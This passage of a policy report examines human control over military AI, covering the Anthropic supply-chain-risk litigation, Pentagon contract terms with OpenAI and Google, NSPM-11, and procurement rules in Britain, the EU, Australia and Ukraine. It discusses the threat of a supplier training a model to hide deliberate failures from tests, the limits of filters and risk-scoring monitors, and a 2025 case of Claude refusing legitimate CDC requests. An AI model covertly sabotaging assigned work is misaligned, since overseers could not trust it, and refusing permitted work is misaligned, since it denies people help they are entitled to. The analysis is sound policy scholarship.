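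The appeals court, by contrast, attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal, not its public criticism, in an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

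The technical disagreement is narrower than the rulings suggest. Anthropic can't tamper with a model the department already has, but it could in principle train the next one to refuse or fail at certain tasks. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before use, and Lin found nothing in the record showing why those tests would miss such a change. Tests can miss a rare behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden, but that risk exists with every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

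The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Judge Lin's ruling in California went against the wider measures, which covered civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business. The government says that Anthropic's win there doesn't undo the other designation, because the two are separate actions (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

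On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this case too.

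### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. It said the deal contained the two restrictions Anthropic had wanted, although it also accepted use for "all lawful purposes". Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, examines the clauses OpenAI published. They mostly tie the sensitive uses to existing rules, including Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons, whereas Anthropic had wanted to prohibit certain uses even if the government considered them lawful.

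Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve weapons that pick their own targets, so a promise to follow it doesn't rule such weapons out. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when it was signed, and the published text cites the directive's January 2023 version. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon would have to follow the 2023 version when using OpenAI's models, even if it later loosened the directive. But the wording that would settle this is not public.

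On 2 March, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments. The new terms bar the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Tillipman points out that "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. The amendments added nothing on weapons.

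Google and Elon Musk's xAI also received Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in 2025. These were other transaction agreements, whose terms are negotiated individually, so the award alone doesn't show which limits Google kept or gave up. Government customers can also add Google's Gemini to an existing software licence. The licence's ordinary commercial terms then usually apply, because changing them would mean renegotiating the whole deal. Google's limits may therefore differ from one government office to the next.

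### What each kind of limit can enforce

Suppliers have the right to negotiate restrictions on how their AI is used, and ordinary commercial purchases start from the supplier's standard terms. Enforcing those restrictions is much harder, especially on a classified network.

| Limit | What it can do on a classified network | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Tell officials which uses the supplier has ruled out, and support a later claim | Reveal a forbidden use to the supplier, or stop it |
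| Safeguard run by the supplier | Block or flag a request when it arrives | Check what people or weapons do with the answer |
| Right to withdraw service | End support and the supply of new models | Undo a past use, or switch off a model the supplier can't reach |

Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. It couldn't see the department's prompts, so if an officer had used Claude to direct an autonomous weapon, the company might never have found out. Even a supplier that discovers a breach has few quick remedies. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, the supplier usually has to keep working and claim money later, while under an "other transaction agreement" it has only the remedies the two sides wrote in. If the model reaches the military inside another company's product, as Claude did in Palantir's Maven, the limits may depend on a private agreement between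 the two companies.

A contract clause restricting use still has some value. OpenAI couldn't normally sue over a violation of other people's constitutional rights, but it could claim that the government had broken their contract. Military lawyers may also advise against a use that the contract plainly forbids.

OpenAI relies more on its safety stack, the monitoring and filtering software around the model. It says that its models will run only in the cloud, that it has "full discretion" over the filters, and that its own security-cleared staff will be involved. Tillipman considers the safety stack potentially the most meaningful protection, because software can stop a forbidden use as it happens. The contract permits all lawful purposes, however, so it is unclear what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use.

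Filters also may not be able to detect whether a human is controlling the weapon. Suppose a program asks the model which of 40 vehicles are most likely to be tanks. The request could be identical whether an officer will study the answer or a drone will attack the first vehicle on the list. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need records from the weapon as well as from its own model. Running the model only in the cloud keeps it out of the drone, but software in a data centre could still direct drones by radio.

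The military version of Claude also had a monitor, which gave prompts a risk score. Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything, so the company couldn't use it to enforce its limits. A Pentagon inspector with access to the scores could still use them to find prompts worth checking.

Safeguards can also block legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths before anyone had time to fix it.

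Withdrawal is the most drastic of these options. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it hasn't disclosed the notice period or the procedure. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But the government may not let a supplier leave at once. Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk, yet ordered it to keep providing its services for up to six months. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if the company tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

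### The terms in NSPM-11

In June the president turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, requires them to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a ban on "kill switches".

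As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, including those on which the companies are only subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The White House text also orders agencies to quickly bring in the most advanced models from "multiple vendors", but it doesn't require several suppliers for each need. An agency could buy one company's model for intelligence and another's for logistics, and still depend on a single supplier for each.

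NSPM-11 does not clearly prohibit usage limits, although much of the commentary suggests it does. Breaking Defense and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) both read it as ordering agencies to drop companies that want to restrict government use. The text names no company and doesn't mention usage policies. It is about a supplier's ability to interfere, and Anthropic's clauses gave the company no such ability. Read literally, the rule fits OpenAI's filters better, because OpenAI says it can update them at its own discretion. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so some of the terms may be secret.

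The ban on kill switches is compatible with human control by operators. A programme office can still require a drone to break off within two seconds of a soldier's command. The ban may also help operators keep control, since enemy hackers could try to take over a switch that a supplier can operate remotely.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate a defence secretary, but neither chooses the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The argument applies to good limits as well as bad ones, because a supplier allowed to rule out autonomous weapons could also rule out helping a particular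 ally.

The second argument is about reliability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. As an example, Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Such a call would be as unworkable against a ballistic missile as the permission rule imposed on Patriot crews in 2003.

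Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Still, a commander could reasonably worry about a supplier that debates an operation while it is under way. In April the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military supplies during a war and sided with the department (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

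### The companies' case

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. His argument for limits was that the maker knows its model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

Permitting "any lawful use" doesn't settle whether the software is reliable enough for a particular use. The law of war may allow an attack on a column of tanks, but a model might still mistake a tractor for one of them. The Pentagon can reply that its own testers are responsible for finding such errors, but it is shrinking their office, which makes the reply less convincing.

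Amodei also argued that the law has gaps. He wrote that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, software could combine scattered records that an agency may lawfully hold into profiles of millions of people. The gap is more basic for weapons, because the main American rules on autonomy are a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

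Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting on their own behalf. Many were defending a company's freedom to disagree with the government and didn't necessarily share Anthropic's view of autonomous weapons. OpenAI itself also said the government shouldn't have applied the designation to Anthropic.

Anthropic knew how Claude failed in the company's own tests, but it couldn't see the missions, the sensors or the people checking the answers. The department knew about those but knew less about the model. A contract could use both kinds of knowledge by having the supplier list the tasks for which it considers the model unreliable, and barring each of those uses until the model passes government trials with real crews. The government would still make the final decision, but only after producing evidence.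 This wouldn't satisfy a company that objects to a use on principle, as Anthropic partly did to mass surveillance.

Anthropic's restriction covered fully autonomous weapons but not targeting software, as long as a person approved each strike. An officer could have complied with it while accepting nearly every recommendation the software made. This is the most common problem with human control, and even full acceptance of Anthropic's terms would have done little to address it.

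### Why contracts are a weak place for these rules

Tillipman's article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that the United States is drifting into "regulation by contract". Unlike a law, a contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can change it in private, without public debate. OpenAI's surveillance terms, for example, changed within days under pressure from users and employees, and the public learned of the change from a social media post. When the parties disagree about what is lawful, the government acts on its own reading and the dispute comes later. The government is also removing standard procurement rules, so more depends on what each company can negotiate. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions.

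The Pentagon's buying requirements can become de facto rules beyond the military, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). By March, the agency that handles much civilian procurement had proposed its own clause to stop AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's policies.

The Lieber Institute piece on procurement is more hopeful, arguing that contracts are a useful way to govern military AI. The two positions are compatible because one concerns the supplier's obligations to the government and the other concerns the government's obligations to the supplier. A government that wants an abort command can test it and refuse to pay if it fails, but a supplier that wants to prevent a use can rarely see what the customer is doing and has little power to stop it. Contracts are therefore a good way to get human control built into a product, but they do little to restrict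 the government that bought it. The Senate committee's draft rules on autonomous weapons would, if enacted, bind the department whichever company it bought from.

### What other suppliers may conclude

The designation did immediate damage. Trade associations told the California court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

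Tillipman expects companies to respond by accepting whatever terms the government wants. Competition adds to the pressure to agree. Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and predicted that at least one rival, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon asked. These are predictions, and nobody has yet shown that a supplier dropped a planned safeguard because of what happened to Anthropic.

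Some evidence suggests that suppliers still have bargaining power. During the dispute, Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store, and OpenAI obtained tighter terms on surveillance after its customers and staff complained. The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a powerful newer model that Breaking Defense reported was in use at the NSA. A company whose product has no equal can probably still bargain, but a small firm that depends on one Pentagon contract probably can't.

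Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for arguing in public, while its private negotiations stayed respectful. The punishment's effect on suppliers' candour may matter more for human control than its effect on their usage policies. If other suppliers conclude that public criticism is risky, they will probably still warn officials in private about what their models do badly, since disclosing known dangers helps them qualify for the government contractor defence. But they may stop giving these warnings publicly, and Congress, outside researchers and allied buyers would then hear less about where the software fails.

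## Do buying rules outside the United States carry human control further?

Britain, the European Union, Australia and Ukraine also tie money or approval for military AI to some form of human control. Britain gives its officials a detailed directive, and the EU refuses to fund certain weapons. Australia relies on legal reviews and on advice to project teams, while Ukraine lets combat units choose much of what they buy. An older legal check, the weapon review, applies in all of these countries.

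### Weapon reviews under Article 36

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting people in war. Under its Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia, Ukraine and every EU member state have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews weapons under its own rules.

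The duty begins when a state studies a weapon, which should be early enough to influence the design. But lawyers need to know how the weapon performs, and much of that information exists only after engineers have built and tested something. The Lieber Institute piece on procurement points out that developers settle the software's structure, its training data and the means of human oversight early, and that later changes are often difficult and costly.

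Suppose military lawyers first see a tank-hunting drone when it is ready for delivery, and find it has no abort command. They could reject it and waste years of work, or approve it only for open country with no civilians nearby. Restricting its use is much easier to agree on, but the drone would still have no abort command. If the lawyers had read the first draft of the requirements, they could have asked for one while it was still cheap to add.

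The legal question is also narrower than the question of human control. A drone that operators struggle to stop may still have lawful uses, such as attacking a tank column in an empty desert, so it could pass the review. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs a review. The treaty doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn whether one changed a design.

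The Lieber Institute piece suggests that companies bring lawyers, ethics staff and engineers together at fixed points in development, starting when they freeze the requirements. They would then raise legal questions at a useful time, but they would be checking their own work. A government that wanted the same early influence would have to instruct its own buyers, as Britain has done.

### Britain's directive on dependable AI

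The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies more widely than the American Directive 3000.09, whose senior review covers only certain weapons and excludes research. JSP 936 covers software that recognises objects in images or suggests a course of action, so a British version of Maven would fall under it. It applies as soon as anyone identifies a possible use for AI in a new capability, and it covers research at every technology readiness level.

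JSP 936 calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase about human judgment, this leaves each project to work out how much is enough. The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it believes compliance depends on how a system does its job. It expects that teams can modify almost any concept to give people meaningful control. The directive will therefore mainly change designs and rarely stop a project outright.

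The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice that teams should follow as far as possible. The difference matters for several of the measures that research supports.

| Measure | Status in JSP 936 |
|---|---|
| Analyse which tasks fall to people and which to the AI, in every mode of use | Must |
| Involve users in testing, including after developers retrain the AI | Must |
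| Keep the AI's behaviour within bounds, for example of area, time or function | Must |
| Make suppliers demonstrate that they are competent | Must |
| Identify other sources of information when the AI advises an operator | Should |
| Have an expert check the AI's output when it supports a risky decision | Should |
| Cover access to data, algorithms and models in the contract | Should |

The duty to involve users again after retraining is especially valuable because operators may check a more accurate model less carefully. A second source of information and an expert check would do the most to reduce automation bias, but both are only recommended. The contract terms that would give the ministry access to the model are also only recommended.

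Teams also give each use of AI an ethical risk rating, which determines who approves it. The organisation that runs the project approves uses rated minor or moderate, and a defence-wide body approves those rated major. Uses rated severe or critical go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

The rating is based on the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. As with the American system safety standard, a team could therefore count a nominal human check as a safeguard, in this case so that someone less senior approves the project. JSP 936 singles out AI in weapons, but the duty to refer such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit appears to depend on the same rating. Trials with planted errors could close this loophole too.

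British teams that can't meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. A cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" in many respects, because many of the supporting tools were still in development. This flexibility is realistic, but it means that a "must" in the directive doesn't show what teams actually do.

### What Britain has reported so far

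Seventeen UK defence organisations, including the Army and the agency that buys submarines, have each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officers submit yearly statements on how their organisations follow the policy, backed by auditable evidence. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the statements and describes the work as "at a formative stage".

The officers' most significant problem was a shortage of qualified people, which appeared in all the statements. Some organisations also said they urgently needed more consistent contract terms. The report warns of duplicated work where organisations lack the maturity to be "intelligent customers", meaning buyers who can judge what a supplier offers. The statements are self-assessments, but they are not purely promotional, since the organisations admit they lack staff.

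The officers don't test or certify systems, and the UK Ministry of Defence describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". Their report doesn't name any system that a team redesigned, delayed or stopped because of the directive. It includes a promise to act on its "recommendations" but doesn't list them. The report is good evidence that Britain has made people responsible for the policy, but very weak evidence that operators have gained better controls.

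Money is part of the difficulty. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record a warning that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for training, skills and technical assurance. The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were then among the first to try the directive. Two years later, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) still examined practical challenges in applying it.

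Contracts are another weak point. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that they don't yet set out the duty to keep monitoring an AI system in concrete terms. The ministry's standard clauses on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and don't cover training data or the numerical weights that make up a model. CSIS wants each contract to list the events that should prompt a decision on retraining, such as falling accuracy or reports from operators, and to name the person who decides. An operator who kept seeing false targets would then know that a report had to reach that person.

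The rules on procurement speed contain less about human control. Britain's Integrated Procurement Model of 2024 allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. Goussac and Boulanin found that it does not explain how buyers should take the commitment to responsible AI into account. Under the model, experts challenge assumptions at the start of a programme. They could ask how an operator will stop the system, but the model does not instruct them to.

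Britain has also had a three-month fast-track procurement process for software and AI since April 2026, according to CSIS. Contracts above £20 million had previously taken an average of six and a half years to award. In the invented competition for the tank-hunting drone, one bidder spent three months on crew trials alone. A British buyer could run such trials after the award if the contract requires them. They are increasingly needed because Britain plans a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes.

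The ministry has also built the AI Model Arena to test models before buying them. It launched the arena as a pilot with the British company Advai in November 2025, and the arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* (2026). The arena tests models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A model could do well on all four and still have an interface that leads operators to approve its mistakes. CSIS says that the arena has not been permanently established and that there is no set process for using its results to monitor systems in service.

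A newer handbook from the Defence AI Centre may help fill this gap. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it stresses that users should be represented alongside technical and business staff, so that teams test a system both operationally and technically. Adding crews and planted errors to the arena would be a natural next step.

### The European Defence Fund

The EU takes a simpler approach and withholds money. The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development and has €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) bars it from paying to develop "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control". That control must extend to "selection and engagement decisions when carrying out strikes against humans". Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls the regulation the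 first legally binding act at international level to explicitly address autonomy in weapons.

The wording leaves designers considerable discretion. It requires only the "possibility" of control, so a weapon with an optional approval step might qualify even if its users later switched that step off. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "meaningful human control". A consortium might also argue that the tank-hunting drone strikes vehicles, not humans, even though tanks carry crews.

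The regulation also allows the Fund to support early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes", which would presumably include systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Unlike the American exemption for such defences, the EU exception doesn't require operators to supervise them. Defensive projects still have to pass the Fund's general ethics checks.

Those checks take place before anyone signs a funding agreement:

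1. The companies and institutes applying for the money write an ethics self-assessment.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, screens the proposal with help from independent experts.
3. If the proposal raises serious ethical issues, it may go through a fuller assessment.
4. The Commission rejects an unacceptable proposal, and writes conditions for sensitive work into the funding agreement.

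Conditions in a funding agreement could do a lot to secure human control. If an expert doubted that an operator could stop a weapon in time, they could ask for crew trials before engineers built it, and the applicants would get the money only if they agreed. The Fund's influence may also exceed its share of the cost, because its ban applies to the whole project even though it normally pays at most 20% of the cost of a prototype, plus bonuses.

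The Fund also addresses the "valley of death" between research and procurement. Before it supports a prototype, applicants must show that at least two participating countries intend to buy the product or use the technology. A funded prototype with a good abort control therefore has likely customers from the start, which much American research on human control lacks.

However, the Fund gives applicants no reason to exceed the minimum. Its general criteria for choosing between proposals include innovation, competitiveness and cross-border cooperation, but not human control. A proposal that passes the ethics checks gets no extra credit for a better abort function unless the evaluators treat it as a technical advance. The Fund's rules also don't cover weapons that EU countries develop with only their own money.

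### Has the EU bar changed any design?

There is no well-known case of the Commission refusing a proposal or having it redesigned because of the bar. The number of unsuccessful proposals doesn't show whether the bar had an effect, because most fail in ordinary competition. The Commission received 295 proposals in the 2024 round (European Commission, 2025) and 410 in the 2025 round, of which it chose 57, worth €1.07 billion (Dell'Omodarme, 2026). The bar may also have worked without leaving a trace, if it led applicants to drop or change ideas before applying.

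It is too early to look for effects of the European Defence Fund on soldiers' equipment. Its first projects started in 2023, and none had finished by the time of the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025).

Outsiders have trouble checking the screening. When someone asked the Commission for its screening documents in 2024, the Commission extended its deadline and the requester later appealed (*Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*, 2024). The campaign network ENAAT (2025) calls the applicants' self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise". As evidence, it points out that the Commission excluded no companies from the 2021 round under the EU's general financial rules. Those rules are separate from the bar on autonomous weapons, so the lack of exclusions is weak evidence of how strictly the Commission applies the bar.

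The Commission doesn't publish the names of the experts either, although it normally does for other EU programmes. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts of interest*, from December 2024, found that the Commission relied largely on what the experts disclosed about themselves. It did not systematically check their investments or family ties, so an undeclared conflict could easily go unnoticed. The Ombudsman also examined nine cases in which experts had declared a possible conflict. The Commission had handled all nine sensibly, removing the experts at least from the proposals concerned.

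### Australia's reviews and advice

Australia carries out Article 36 reviews as part of what it calls a "system of control". Its 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons describes a system that runs from design and testing through training and targeting rules to the use of the weapon. This is a sensible way to think about the tank-hunting drone under jamming, when only earlier decisions can limit what it does. But the paper doesn't measure how well the system works.

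*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Australian defence scientists published in 2021 after a workshop, offers project teams a checklist and a table for recording ethical risks. For riskier projects, it proposes that the contractor supply a written plan for meeting legal and ethical requirements. A buyer who made that plan a contract deliverable could ask for it to include crew trials. But the method is advice that teams can ignore, and it is unclear how many contracts have included such a plan.

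Australian forces also have to work with allies who describe human control differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" with the British "meaningful human control" and a third phrase from NATO. An officer in a coalition could encounter all three while using the same targeting screen. Agreeing on a test, such as how many planted errors a crew catches, would help that officer more than agreeing on the wording.

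### Ukraine's marketplace

Ukraine has the strongest reason to hurry. It uses cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery, and Russian jamming cuts operators' radio links. Its forces therefore use drones that can carry out part of an attack by themselves. In April 2023 the government set up Brave1, which brings together military units, technology companies and investors. Units can now buy directly from Brave1's online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, ground robots and surveillance software, according to Goussac and Boulanin.

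Direct purchase removes several layers between a weapon's users and its buyers. A crew whose drone doesn't respond to abort commands can choose another model next time, without waiting for a programme office to change a specification. The supplier also has a strong reason to fix the fault, because other units choose from the same catalogue.

But crews are not ideal judges of human control, because they don't notice when they have approved a false target. A unit under attack will care most about hitting the enemy despite jamming, and the civilians whom a mistake would hurt have no say in the purchase. One unit also can't easily run the dozens of trials needed to tell whether an abort command is reliable or just happened to work.

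Ukraine does have a check before purchase. Goussac and Boulanin relay a report that technologies must pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 funds or markets them. The review is meant to show that they comply with Ukrainian law, the laws of war and standards compatible with NATO's. If reviewers see a product while its developer is still seeking development funding, they could influence the design as early as the EU's experts do. But few details are public, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the review is or how many products it rejects.

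In a 2024 consultation paper, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation said it did not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence, because of the need to innovate quickly. This is easy to defend in a war for national survival, but it means that human control depends on the Brave1 review, the laws of war and each unit's judgement.

EU money could commit some Ukrainian companies to human control. In December 2025 the EU opened the European Defence Fund to Ukraine. A Ukrainian company that joins a project under the Fund must accept the Fund's bar on weapons without meaningful human control, even though its own government plans no similar rule. The company could still sell other drones at home without accepting that condition.

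### Which rule acts first, and which leaves a record?

| Rule | When it first applies | What officials can withhold | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | At the study of a new weapon, though in practice often later | Legal approval | Usually nothing |
| Britain's JSP 936 | When someone identifies a possible use for AI | Approval to proceed | The directive and a summary of the officers' statements |
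| European Defence Fund | Before a research or development grant | EU money | The rule and the winning projects |
| Australia's ethical AI method | When a project team chooses to use it | Nothing by itself | The method |
| Ukraine's Brave1 review | Before Brave1 funds or markets a product | Funding and a place in the catalogue | The catalogue, but little about the review |

As written, JSP 936 applies earliest, before there is a design or a supplier. The EU bar applies slightly later but is stricter. A British team can adapt a requirement it can't meet, while a European consortium whose weapon falls under the bar is ineligible for the funding. The EU rule is therefore probably the earliest one that a company deciding what to design can't negotiate away, provided the screening experts recognise that the weapon falls under it.

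Britain leaves the best public record of how officials carry out their policy. The American test office's reports on Patriot were better evidence of what crews could do, but they are no longer on its website. None of the four foreign systems regularly publishes an equivalent.

In its next summary, Britain could include the number of projects at each level of risk and the number that officials changed or stopped. The European Commission could publish the same figures for its ethics screening without naming any companies.
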